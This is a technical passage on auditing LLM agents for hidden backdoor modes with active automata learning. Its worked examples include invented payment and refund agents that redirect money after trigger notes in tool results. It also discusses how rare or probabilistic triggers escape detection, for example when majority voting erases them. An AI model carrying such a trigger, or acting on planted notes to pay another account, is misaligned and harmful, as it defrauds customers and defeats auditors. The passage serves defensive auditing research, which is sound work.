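An auditor who has the model's weights can use them to help choose messages. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. They scored 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. For a model with a trigger related to Harry Potter, the top ten groups scored 0.74 on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. For a backdoor triggered by a literal marker, the top ten scored 0.34. They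 had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so another auditor's prompts might contain nothing as useful. Still, high-scoring groups would be sensible candidates for new symbols, even if nobody yet knows what behavior they set off.

### When two messages under one symbol behave differently

Sooner or later, two messages under the same symbol may produce different behavior. The alphabet is then too coarse, and the auditor can repair it by splitting the symbol. This is called abstraction refinement. With the payment agent, it could go like this:

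1. The learner tries "look up" followed by "pay". The mapper returns a note that the supplier has moved offices, and the agent pays the account on the invoice.
2. A later test uses the same two symbols, but this time the note mentions a change of auditor. The agent pays another account.
3. The auditor runs both versions again several times, with the same invoice and exact wording, to make sure that the difference isn't random.
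4. If the difference remains, no deterministic machine can have one transition for "look up". The auditor replaces it with "look up, plain note" and "look up, auditor note".
5. The auditor tries more notes to find out where the boundary lies. The agent might react to any mention of an auditor, or only to a change of auditor.
6. Learning resumes with the larger alphabet. Earlier replies remain useful because the mapper saved the text of each note and can assign each one to the right new symbol.

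In a longer sequence, several messages may differ between the normal run and the strange one. The auditor can find the one that matters by combining the two runs. With eight messages, the first test uses messages one to four from the strange run and five to eight from the normal run. If the strange behavior still appears at the end, the important change is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. If replies are repeatable, three such tests, each halving the remaining range, narrow the search to one position. The effect of the message there may still depend on earlier ones, as when a trigger consists of several cues in order.

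Howar, Steffen and Merten automated alphabet refinement in a 2011 paper, and Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager also worked on refining a mapper's abstraction. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) describes the method of Howar and colleagues as grouping messages by how the target responds to them. The resulting categories fit the target well but lack human-readable descriptions, such as "notes about auditors", which is why the fifth step matters for an audit report.

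Refinement can correct a coarse symbol, but it begins only after a message has fired the trigger, so it doesn't make the trigger any more likely to fire the first time.

### Growing the alphabet in stages

A large alphabet also makes learning more expensive, so Maehren and colleagues started with a small one. They first scanned each server to find out which features it supported and removed the symbols for the rest. Learning then went through four alphabets, each containing the one before:

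1. the messages of a normal connection
2. optional messages, messages that only a client should receive, and the connection reset
3. 28 messages based on known cryptographic attacks
4. other unexpected messages, including some from related protocols

The researchers then repeated the process with more kinds of opening message. They chose this order to get a fairly detailed model early, because learning could fail at any point on a server they didn't control.

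An agent audit could follow the same pattern. The first alphabet would contain the agent's everyday tasks, and the second would add tool results, dates and new sessions. The third would add suspected triggers, and the fourth would add malformed or out-of-place messages. If learning failed in the third stage, the auditor would still have a model of the agent's normal work. A difference between the models from two stages would also be easier to explain than a strange state in one large machine, because the auditor could check the new symbols first.

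### Conditions in place of symbols

Splitting symbols works badly for amounts, dates and other ordered values. Symbolic automata instead label each transition with a condition. A payment agent's automaton could have one transition for amounts below 10,000 and another for amounts of 10,000 or more, which together would cover every possible invoice.

Irie and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns symbolic Mealy machines. It tries a few concrete values, builds an ordinary Mealy machine from the replies, and then extends each value to a range. In one example, the values 2, 7 and 10 lead to one result and 5 leads to another. The algorithm assigns 5 and 6 to the second result and all other whole numbers to the first. If the guess about 6 is wrong, a counterexample corrects it.

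They prove that the process ends after a finite number of queries. If the target has n states and the learner needs s concrete values to work out all the conditions, it makes at most n + s equivalence queries. The proof assumes that the conditions belong to a learnable family, such as ranges of whole numbers, and that every counterexample uses only values from a suitable finite set.

The experiments met these assumptions because the program that answered the equivalence queries already had the target's state machine. With this help, the learner recovered a model of an automatic gearbox in 41 minutes, using 66 equivalence queries and about 86,000 output queries. An auditor has no such program, so if an agent misbehaves only for invoices between 5,000 and 5,010, the auditor has to test an amount in that range to find the misbehavior.

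Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, avoid depending on a lucky choice, but they need to know more at the start. Their method requires a finite list of conditions that the target might use and a finite list of rules that it might use to compute outputs. From these lists, the tester chooses a small set of representative inputs that meets two requirements:

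- If two conditions can be true of the same input, the set contains an input for which both are true.
- If two output rules give different results somewhere in that overlap, the set contains an input in the overlap that shows the difference.

Huang and Peleska prove that if two machines built from these lists agree on every sequence of representative inputs, they agree on every sequence of inputs. The proof replaces the inputs in a sequence with representatives, one at a time. For any input, there is a representative that satisfies the same condition in each machine, so each machine takes the same transition as it would on the original input. If the two machines' output rules differ on those transitions, the tester can choose a representative that exposes the difference.

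In their example, the inputs are all the integers. The conditions test whether a number is positive, whether it is even, and whether it lies between −10 and 10, and the output rules include doubling and squaring. The four inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14 are enough to represent all the integers. In one state, one faulty machine checks whether a number is positive instead of whether it is even. Given the input sequence 7, 14, the correct machine outputs 14 and 14, while the faulty one outputs 14 and 15.

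The tester also needs an upper bound on the number of states and a reliable reset to learn an unknown machine with this method. Huang and Peleska expect to get the conditions and output rules by analyzing the source code. That could work for an agent's harness, where the code may contain a rule such as "ask for approval above 10,000", but not for the model's weights.

An auditor can still apply the result to structured fields by stating an assumption, for example that any date trigger takes effect on 1 January of some year from 2025 to 2035 and stays active from then on. These 11 possible dates divide the calendar into 12 periods, so testing one date in each period covers every such trigger. A trigger that is active on only one day in March would violate the assumption, so the guarantee would not apply to it. Conditions such as "messages that sound bureaucratic" or "notes about a change of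 auditor" are hard even to state precisely, and an auditor who thought of one in advance could give it its own symbol.

### Using a language model to write the mapper

A language model could do much of the mapper's work. It could write hundreds of supplier notes on different subjects, suggest categories the auditor hadn't thought of, and sort free-text replies into output symbols. This would be most useful for content triggers, where the main difficulty is covering the variety of possible content.

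It would also make the mapper less reliable. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to prepare harmless questions meant to make a model use the word "dormant". The word appeared in the replies to between 22% and 65% of the questions, depending on the model and its training. A symbol that meant "get the agent to say dormant" would therefore often fail, so the learner would see different behavior after the same input. The mapper could reduce this confusion by reporting in its output whether the word appeared. If the auditor controls the conversation history, the mapper could also insert the word into one of the agent's earlier replies.

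Rewriting could remove the trigger. Lu and colleagues tested a combined trigger whose keyword was the meaningless string "cf", which a language model asked to produce natural English would probably leave out. A model that sorts replies could similarly misclassify an unusual payment as routine. If the provider updates the model during the audit, the meaning of every symbol may change slightly.

It is probably safest to have the language model write the messages before the audit and to save their exact text, so that the mapper only has to choose among them. Ordinary code can then read the tool calls, and the language model only has to classify replies that contain no tool calls.

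## Get repeatable answers from a random agent

Standard learners depend on a system always giving the same replies to the same inputs, as a turnstile does. But an agent given the same instructions may pay an invoice on one run and ask a clarifying question on the next. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents built on four models 8,000 times and found 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs on the same question.

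### How one odd reply becomes a false state

A learner can't observe states directly, so it tells them apart by how the agent replies to later inputs. It treats two input sequences as reaching the same state if every continuation it has tried gives the same replies after both, and a single difference separates them. Suppose a harmless supplier note has no effect on the payment agent, but the agent asks a clarifying question before one payment in 20. If the question happens to come up when the learner tries "look up, pay" and not when it tries "pay", the learner adds a second state to its hypothesis. This false state looks just like the hidden mode the auditor hopes to find. The learner then tries every symbol from that state, which takes more queries and produces more odd replies.

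The learner can also get a different answer when it repeats a sequence. In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) call this a conflict, meaning that no machine of the intended type could produce both answers. Standard learners can't withdraw a conclusion, so they have to rebuild their data from the start. The risk grows with query length. If each step has a 1% chance of an odd reply, a 20-step query has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

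### Where the randomness comes from

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation in an agent by the layer where each enters. The table adapts that list to an audit and adds the mapper.

| Source | What changes between runs | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model draws each token at random from its probabilities; a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common | Fix the random seed, or set the temperature to zero |
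| Server arithmetic | The probabilities themselves shift slightly | Run the model on controlled hardware in a deterministic mode |
| Context | Memory or retrieved documents differ | Save and replay the exact text that the model receives |
| Tools | A database or web page returns something new | Use simulated or recorded results |
| Harness | A timeout or retry sends the agent down another path | Fix the version and the time limits |
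| Model version | The provider updates the model without notice | Request a fixed version and rerun reference sequences |
| Mapper | The same reply receives two different labels | Label with ordinary code and keep the transcripts |

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes how a slightly different tool result can lead an agent to take a different series of actions, even when the model always picks its most likely token.

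An agent's tool calls are much more repeatable than the wording of its replies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. This supports basing output symbols on tool calls. Many of the argument differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice", and the mapper can remove those by putting values into a standard form. It must not do this to the account number in a payment, because that is the argument an attacker would change. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may well be more consistent.

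Vague requests also made arguments less consistent, with a score of 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. Wording the mapper's messages precisely is therefore an easy way to reduce noise.

### Making the model deterministic

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but it doesn't guarantee the same output. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the makeup of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on individual tokens was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so server variation mostly matters when the top tokens have similar probabilities.

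Engineers can remove this source of randomness by rewriting the low-level routines so that a request's result doesn't depend on the rest of its batch, but the rewritten routines are slower. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer made all 11 requests in its batch use them, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each computation to control its shape. It generates the same tokens every time, with 15% to 324% more throughput than the rewritten routines.

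Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this caching can change answers even at temperature zero and with requests sent one at a time. Active learning is especially prone to the problem because the learner keeps extending sequences it has already sent. An auditor who controls the server should turn the cache off or check that the deterministic mode covers it, but neither is usually possible through a provider's service.

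Making the agent deterministic throughout an audit can also hide behavior. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so a redirected payment that begins with a token of 10% probability will never appear, though customers who use the agent at a normal temperature would still see it. A fixed seed has a similar drawback because it shows only one of the possible draws. It makes more sense to search with the agent's normal settings and many recorded seeds, then use deterministic replay to study any strange run.

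### Majority voting

The usual remedy for noise is to repeat a query and keep the most common answer. Maehren and colleagues did this only when a server contradicted an earlier reply. They took the most common of seven replies, overwrote the stored reply with it, and restarted the learner, which could rebuild most of its model from stored replies without contacting the server again.

If the wrong reply has a 10% chance of appearing on each run and the runs are independent, a vote of seven fails when at least four are wrong:

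35(0.1)⁴(0.9)³ + 21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.0027

That is 0.27%, so 1,000 different queries would still leave two or three wrong entries on average. The chance of at least one is about 93%, and one may be enough to create a false state. With 15 votes per query, the chance of at least one wrong entry falls to about 3%.

These figures also assume a vote on every query. Voting only after a conflict works when noise is rare, as it is on most TLS servers. With a 10% error rate, about 100 of the 1,000 first answers would be wrong, and the learner might never repeat some of those queries.

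Ferreira and colleagues designed a system that recovers from mistakes with less work by storing every observation in a tree outside the learner. When a new answer conflicts with the tree, the system removes the contradicted entries, restarts the learner and answers its earlier queries from the remaining entries. It can keep the most recent answer, which suits a target that has changed, or the most frequent one, which suits random noise. In simulations based on 36 real systems, it learned the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, against 79.5% for standard learners with voting. However, the noise affected at most 0.1% of symbols, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on an agent that varies in one reply out of ten.

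### A vote can erase the hidden mode

Voting treats the less common reply as a mistake. That makes sense when a network delay has cut a server's reply short, but when an agent sends one payment in ten to the wrong account, that money has really been sent. By the same calculation as before, a vote of seven would report this behavior only 0.27% of the time, even though it is what the auditor wants to find.

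*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) similarly found that the L\* learning algorithm itself coped well with random noise and could also eliminate "pathological behaviours".

If a behavior appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for sampling notes.

| How often the behavior appears | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that seven runs include it | Chance that a vote of seven reports it |
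|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99% | 50% |
| 30% | 9 | 92% | 13% |
| 10% | 29 | 52% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 299 | 7% | less than 0.001% |

The figure of 299 runs is for one sequence that already contains the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would need 299 runs for each candidate sequence, or 299,000 for 1,000 sequences. If the behavior appeared 8.7% of the time, the rate Dubiński and colleagues measured with their fishing cue, 33 runs per sequence would be enough.

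The auditor may get more from each run by having the agent read the note and then pay ten invoices in the same conversation. This gives ten chances if the agent chooses an account afresh at each payment, but only one if it settles on an account when it reads the note.

At the very least, the mapper should store how often each reply appeared, so that a minority reply remains visible after the vote.

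### Comparing how often each reply appears

A learner can also compare frequencies directly. It runs each of two sequences many times and asks whether the replies that follow have different probabilities. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. If an output appears f₁ times in n₁ runs after one sequence and f₂ times in n₂ runs after the other, the test separates them when

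|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/α))

where a smaller α makes the test stricter. The test is cautious. With α = 0.05, an observed difference of 10 percentage points counts only after about 740 runs of each sequence, and a difference of one point takes about 74,000.

Other tests need less data. Under Fisher's exact test, six redirected payments in 60 runs with the note and none in 60 without it would give a p-value below 3%. But a learner makes many such comparisons, and 1,000 of them at a 5% threshold would produce up to about 50 false differences. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter than for a single test.

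Tappler and colleagues add a second rule that catches rare behavior sooner. Once there is enough data, the rule separates two sequences if an output has appeared after one and never after the other. It can also separate sequences that lead to the same state. If a harmless reply has a 1% chance of appearing after each sequence, 100 runs of each have a 46% chance of showing it after only one of them. For the payment agent, it would be sensible to reserve this rule for outputs that should never occur, such as paying another account, and to compare frequencies for the rest.

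### Learning a machine with probabilities

Tappler and colleagues use the same test to learn a Markov decision process (MDP), a state machine in which an input can lead to several next states, each with its own probability. In their example, a faulty coffee machine takes a coin and a press of the button, then makes coffee with probability 0.8 or resets itself with probability 0.2. An MDP can represent both results and what follows each, which a Mealy machine can't.

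The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. It runs input sequences many times and counts the outputs.
2. It groups histories that end in the same output and show no statistical difference in what follows. Each group becomes a state.
3. Where it has too few observations to estimate a transition, it sends that transition to a special state called "chaos".
4. Once no path leads to chaos, it tests the hypothesis with a mixture of random and targeted inputs, looking for outputs that the hypothesis rules out or frequencies that don't fit.
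5. It collects more samples of rarely seen sequences and repeats the process.

The chaos state would be useful in an audit because it marks where there is little evidence. The grouping step is less helpful because it keeps histories together until the data separates them, so a mode that rarely appears can stay inside the normal state for a long time.

Tappler and colleagues prove that, under slightly simplified conditions, the learned machine has the correct structure after enough samples, and that its probabilities approach the true ones. They don't say how many samples are enough. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) still describes this algorithm as the closest earlier work. It also cites a 2026 research agenda that lists a finite-sample guarantee for probabilistic systems as an open challenge.

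The method also requires that in these MDPs, the current state, the input and the visible output together determine the next state. An agent could easily break this requirement. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of entering a hidden mode when it reads the note, and that it redirects half its payments in this mode. After one normal payment, the chance that it is in the mode falls to about 5%, after a second to about 3%, and it keeps falling with each further normal payment. Each of these probabilities implies slightly different behavior, so no finite machine of this type fits exactly. If the agent redirected every payment in this mode, the first payment would show whether it was in the mode, and a small machine would be enough.

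### Learners that expect wrong labels

Repeating a question doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary strings represented numbers divisible by three, sampling 30 answers per string. For several strings, more than half the answers were wrong, so a majority vote over more samples would have been even more likely to give the wrong answer.

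Their algorithm, CAPAL, keeps the first answer to each query and relies on many answers together. To decide whether two input sequences lead to the same state, it adds the same m endings to both and calculates D, the fraction of endings on which the yes-or-no labels disagree. If each label has a probability η of being wrong, two sequences that lead to the same state will still disagree when exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which happens with probability p₀ = 2η(1 − η). CAPAL treats the states as the same if

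D ≤ p₀ + τ, where τ = min(τ_max, √(ln(2/α)/(2m)))

For η = 0.1, p₀ is 0.18. With 50 endings, α = 0.05 and no lower cap from τ_max, the threshold is about 0.37, so the labels have to disagree on at least 19 endings before CAPAL separates the states. CAPAL would treat a hidden mode that affects only one ending in 50 as noise.

CAPAL corrects such mistakes with counterexamples. Its proof assumes an error rate below one half and a perfect equivalence query. In the experiments, GPT-4o answered membership queries about machines with 2 to 50 states. It used different prompts, except in the last row below, where it used a program it had written to answer the queries. TTT is the standard learner that Maehren and colleagues used, and LearnAnyway is an older method that replaces suspect labels with counterexamples.

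| Wrong answers | Learned exactly by TTT | By LearnAnyway | By CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| 6.8% | 43% | 50% | 57% |
| 4.7% | 57% | 71% | 82% |
| 4.4% | 46% | 71% | 68% |
| 1.3% | 75% | 79% | 93% |

TTT failed on a quarter of the machines when only 1.3% of answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues also tried an equivalence query that missed a counterexample up to 10% of the time, and CAPAL usually still learned 80% to 95% of the machines. Those misses were independent, so a later attempt could succeed, but an auditor whose alphabet lacks the trigger would miss it every time.

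*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) later used CAPAL with GPT-5.5 to turn instructions for a Minecraft player into state machines, and used failures in the game as counterexamples. In all five trials, the player found a diamond while obeying an instruction to sleep at night. None of the four code-writing agents tested for comparison did both in any trial.

In all this work the language model is the teacher. It answers questions about a rule that exists independently of it, so its answers can be wrong. In an audit the agent is the target, and whatever it does is its real behavior. CAPAL is therefore better suited to errors in the mapper, such as a classifier that always misreads one kind of refusal, than to variation in the agent.

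### Which method to choose

Voting is reasonable if the agent's normal behavior and the suspected mode are both nearly repeatable, as with the backdoors that Huang and colleagues installed. If the mode is probabilistic, the auditor should compare frequencies, and an MDP is the natural model when the alphabet is small enough to sample every transition many times.

For a larger alphabet, the auditor can compromise by learning an ordinary Mealy machine from the most common replies and using it to choose which sequences to repeat, such as each kind of note followed by a payment. Even one redirected payment should then be a reason to investigate. Before starting, the auditor has to decide the rarest behavior the audit is meant to catch, because that determines how many repetitions it needs. An audit that runs each sequence 29 times can't reasonably rule out a mode that appears in 1% of runs, because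 it would miss that mode about three times in four.

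## Learn a first model, with a worked example

Suppose the auditor has chosen an alphabet and can get repeatable replies, by voting if necessary. The learner must then work out which input histories lead to the same state. Two histories lead to different states if some continuation produces different outputs after each of them. Mascherbauer and Aichernig base their proof on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result about yes-or-no machines. According to the theorem, the smallest correct machine has exactly one state for each group of histories that no continuation distinguishes.

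A learner can prove that two histories lead to different states by finding one continuation that produces different outputs, but it can't prove that they lead to the same state, because there are infinitely many continuations. It therefore merges histories provisionally and separates them if a later query shows a difference. If the first model lacks a hidden mode that the alphabet could reach, the learner has merged a history that reaches that mode with one that doesn't.

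### A refund agent with a hidden mode

The following agent is invented. It handles refunds, and the auditor's alphabet has three inputs:

- **r**: the customer requests a refund
- **v**: the customer gives valid identity details
- **x**: a supplier note appears in a tool result

The agent answers a refund request (r) with "ask for identity" before v and "pay customer" after it. Once the agent has read two notes, it answers a refund request after v with "pay another account". It always acknowledges v and x the same way, which the mapper records as "noted". A refund request never changes the agent's state.

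To expose the hidden mode, a test must contain two notes, the identity details, and a refund request, so the shortest such tests have four inputs, for example x x v r.

### The first hypothesis from L\*

Angluin's L\* algorithm keeps its results in an observation table, where each row is a history and each column is an ending. To fill a cell, the learner resets the agent, runs the history and then the ending, and records the reply. (*Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) gives the formal definition for machines with outputs.) The upper part of the table contains the histories that stand for states. The lower part contains each of those histories extended by one input, which shows where the transitions lead.

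The learner can build a hypothesis when the table meets two conditions:

- **Closed:** every row in the lower part matches a row in the upper part. If one doesn't, a transition leads to a state that the table lacks, and the learner moves that row up.
- **Consistent:** if two histories in the upper part have matching rows, they still match after the same extra input. If they don't, the learner adds a column that separates them.

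For the refund agent, the learner starts with the empty history in the upper part and uses r, v and x as endings. In the lower part, the row for v doesn't match, because a refund request after v gives "pay customer". The learner moves v up and adds its three extensions. The table then looks like this, with one query per cell:

| Part | History | then r | then v | then x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (none) | ask for identity | noted | noted |
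| Upper | v | pay customer | noted | noted |
| Lower | r | ask for identity | noted | noted |
| Lower | x | ask for identity | noted | noted |
| Lower | v r | pay customer | noted | noted |
| Lower | v v | pay customer | noted | noted |
| Lower | v x | pay customer | noted | noted |

The table is now closed and consistent, and it has only two distinct rows, so the hypothesis has two states, unverified and verified. The row for x matches the row for the empty history, and the row for v x matches the row for v, so in this model notes have no effect and the agent never pays another account.

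The model is wrong even though all 21 replies are correct. Exposing the hidden mode takes four inputs, and the longest query had three, so repeating these queries would not have helped.

### From two states to six

The learner now checks whether the hypothesis matches the agent. Suppose the search for missed behavior returns the counterexample x x v r, where the hypothesis predicts "pay customer" but the agent pays another account.

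The counterexample proves that the model is wrong but doesn't identify which step caused the error. The original L\* adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table as a row, while a later version adds every suffix as a column, according to *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015). With the later version, the refund agent's table gains the columns v r, x v r and x x v r.

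The column x v r separates the empty history from x. The agent pays the customer when this ending adds the first note, after the empty history, but pays another account when it adds the second note, after x. The same column separates v from v x. The learner moves x and v x to the upper part, extends them, and finds that x x and v x x also have new rows. After it moves those up too, every extension matches an existing row.

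The table below shows the finished upper part without columns v and x, in which every reply is "noted". "Customer" and "other" refer to the account the agent pays.

| History | r | v r | x v r | x x v r | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | ask | customer | customer | other | unverified, no notes |
| v | customer | customer | customer | other | verified, no notes |
| x | ask | customer | other | other | unverified, one note |
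| v x | customer | customer | other | other | verified, one note |
| x x | ask | other | other | other | unverified, two notes |
| v x x | other | other | other | other | verified, two notes |

This is the true machine. It has six states, one for each combination of identity status (verified or unverified) and note count (zero, one or two). Input v takes the agent to the verified state with the same count, and x raises the count until it reaches two. Input r produces a payment to another account in only one state, but the machine needs the other five to track how close the agent is to that state. The full table has 114 cells, but some represent the same input sequence, so the learner needs at most 96 different queries.

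The learner found the identity check on its own because one more input exposes it, but it needed a counterexample to find the effect of the notes. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014), in *The TTT Algorithm*, give a similar example with a file. A command that permits writing has no visible effect until someone opens the file and writes to it, so a learner can easily miss it. They add that without counterexamples, learned machines usually stay very small. A small first model is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no hidden mode.

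The auditor can help the learner by starting with longer endings. If v r and x v r had both been columns from the start, the row for x would have differed from the row for the empty history, and the learner would have found all six states without a counterexample. With only x v r added, the learner would have stopped at five states, because the rows for x and x x would still have matched. But to choose these columns, the auditor would already have to suspect that the number of notes matters.

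### TTT and L#

TTT and L# follow the same principle but use fewer queries. TTT, the algorithm of Isberner and colleagues, replaces the table with a discrimination tree. Each branching point in the tree contains an ending, each branch stands for a reply, and each leaf is a state. To find the state a history leads to, the learner runs the history followed by the ending at the top of the tree, takes the branch that matches the reply, and repeats this with the next ending until it reaches a leaf. So it runs only the endings on that path, whereas L\* runs every column for every row.

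When TTT receives a counterexample, it finds a step where the hypothesis moves to the wrong state and splits that state in two. It then replaces the long ending taken from the counterexample with shorter ones. In the file example, Isberner and colleagues start from a log of 15 actions, only three of which matter. TTT ends up storing the same information as it would have from those three alone. Shorter endings would be useful if an agent's counterexample came from a long customer conversation, because the learner may rerun a stored ending many times.

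L# comes from Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*. It stores every reply in an observation tree, which has a node for each history that the learner has run. Two nodes are *apart* if the learner has run the same inputs from both and seen different outputs. The *basis* is a set of nodes that are all apart from one another, so they certainly represent different states. The *frontier* contains the nodes one input beyond the basis. The algorithm applies four rules:

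1. If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it represents a new state, and the learner moves it into the basis.
2. If the learner hasn't tried some input from a basis node, it tries it.
3. If a frontier node could still match two basis nodes, the learner runs a continuation that separates those two. Any reply rules out at least one of them.
4. If the basis is complete and no frontier node is new, the learner matches each frontier node to a basis node that it isn't apart from. This gives a hypothesis for the equivalence query, unless it contradicts a stored reply. In either case, the learner traces any conflict to a wrong match.

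On the refund agent, saving queries has a drawback. In another calculation by hand, both TTT and L# stop at five states after the counterexample x x v r. They run r after v x, get "pay customer", and match v x to the state after v, the only known state that gives that reply. Because no other known state fits, they don't test v x further.

The five-state model predicts that the agent redirects payments only if both notes arrive before the identity details. An auditor who trusted this model might recommend checking identity first, which would not stop the redirected payments. A second counterexample, such as v x x r, reveals the missing state. L\* didn't need a second counterexample because it ran every ending after v x, including some that the other two algorithms skip as unnecessary.

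### How many queries learning takes

TTT and L# both need at most O(kn² + n log m) output queries, where

- k is the number of input symbols,
- n is the number of states in the smallest correct machine,
- m is the length of the longest counterexample.

The O means the formula omits constant factors. The first term arises because the machine has kn transitions, and the learner may have to compare the destination of each with up to n known states. The second term counts the queries used to process counterexamples. L# needs at most n − 1 equivalence queries, and it can find the faulty step in a counterexample of length m with about log m queries by repeatedly halving the part it searches.

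The bound for L\* is O(kn²m), which grows much faster than TTT's as counterexamples get longer. With 50 symbols, 20 states and a counterexample of 100 inputs, the TTT formula gives about 20,000 and the L\* formula gives 2 million, before constant factors.

Actual runs can take far fewer queries than these worst cases. Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on protocol and bank card models with up to 66 states, and it needed between kn and 4kn queries. At that rate, the refund agent would take between 18 and 72 queries. When they also counted the inputs used to search for counterexamples, all the algorithms they compared performed about equally, probably because the search took up most of the effort. An auditor's choice between TTT and L# therefore matters less than how well the search works. The bounds also assume that counterexamples are supplied, so they leave out the effort of finding them.

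### Should a language model choose the queries?

A language model might pick out two supplier notes in a row as worth trying, using background knowledge that L\* lacks. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, tested whether LLM agents could do the learner's whole job. They gave the agents 80 hidden machines, each with two to nine states, that accepted or rejected strings over a two-letter alphabet. The agent had two tools, one that checked whether the hidden machine accepted a given string and one that checked a proposed machine and returned a counterexample if it was wrong. The agent could make at most twice as many queries as the better of L\* and TTT needed.

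Success fell sharply as the machines grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the machines with four or five states, and Gemini 3 Flash identified 15%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B identified none of them. No model identified more than 25% of the machines with eight or nine states, whereas L\* and TTT identified every machine. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at that size, it used about 46% more queries than TTT. The longest runs took about 20 hours and cost about $50.

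Menaged and colleagues also gave each failed agent's observations to standard passive learners. If one of these could recover the machine, the agent had collected enough information but failed to draw the right conclusion. Otherwise, it had asked the wrong questions. Every model failed in both ways, and the weaker ones mostly by asking the wrong questions. The agents also wasted queries by repeating strings or proposing machines that earlier replies had ruled out, which the classical algorithms never do. After about 60 steps, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, wasted about 20% of its queries this way.

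In 92.5% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also proposed more machines than the hidden machine had states, which is more than the classical algorithms ever need. The experiment counted a proposal the same as any other query. Extra proposals would be a bigger problem in an audit, because checking each one means running a whole set of tests on the agent.

The experiment probably understates what current agents could do, because newer models are stronger and the agents tested could not run code or keep their reasoning from one step to the next. But an agent that could run code would do best to run TTT, which would then choose the queries.

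Language models do better when ordinary code checks their work. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models write regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of sets of strings, from labeled examples. The models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples in their own prompt, so a program checked each proposal and sent back the errors. When the models also received counterexamples and a chance to reflect on earlier mistakes, success on the hardest problems rose from 3.2% to 38.1% in one set and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another.

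For an audit, it seems best to let a classical learner keep the records and choose the routine queries, and to use a language model to suggest longer sequences that might expose a hidden mode. If the language model suggests x x v r, the learner gets its counterexample. A bad suggestion wastes only the runs needed to try it.

### Learning with advice

Some learners also accept general advice about the target. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) expresses this advice as rules for replacing one input sequence with an equivalent one wherever it occurs. For the refund agent, v v → v would be a correct rule, because giving identity details twice has the same effect as giving them once. The learner can then simplify a query and reuse a stored reply instead of running the agent.

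The rules can also expose an error in a hypothesis. If the two sides of a rule lead from the same state to different states, the hypothesis contradicts the rule. The learner can then construct two sequences, one of which must be a counterexample if the rule is correct. A single query shows which one.

Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target. An auditor might assume that a second supplier note adds nothing to the first, and write x x → x. The learner would then shorten x x v r to x v r and record "pay customer" without running the sequence that exposes the hidden mode. Such rules are safest when the auditor can check them in the harness's code, because a rule that only describes how a normal agent should behave assumes what the audit is supposed to test.

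Advice is less dangerous when it affects only the order of the tests. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) gives the learner a reference model of which input sequences avoid errors. If the reference is reliable, the learner can skip the sequences the reference rules out. If it may be wrong, the method mixes tests that follow the reference with a larger set that doesn't depend on it. A bad reference can then waste queries but can't remove tests from the larger set.

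They report that strong knowledge of this kind speeds up learning by orders of magnitude, and limited knowledge speeds it up about tenfold. But the method assumes that once an error occurs, every later reply is also an error. That may be true of a closed session, but an agent that refuses one request can carry out the next, so an auditor shouldn't treat refusals as errors of this kind.

Models from earlier audits can also guide the learner. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) extends L# to use several reference models, which could be the machines learned from previous versions of the agent.

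## Search for behavior the model has missed

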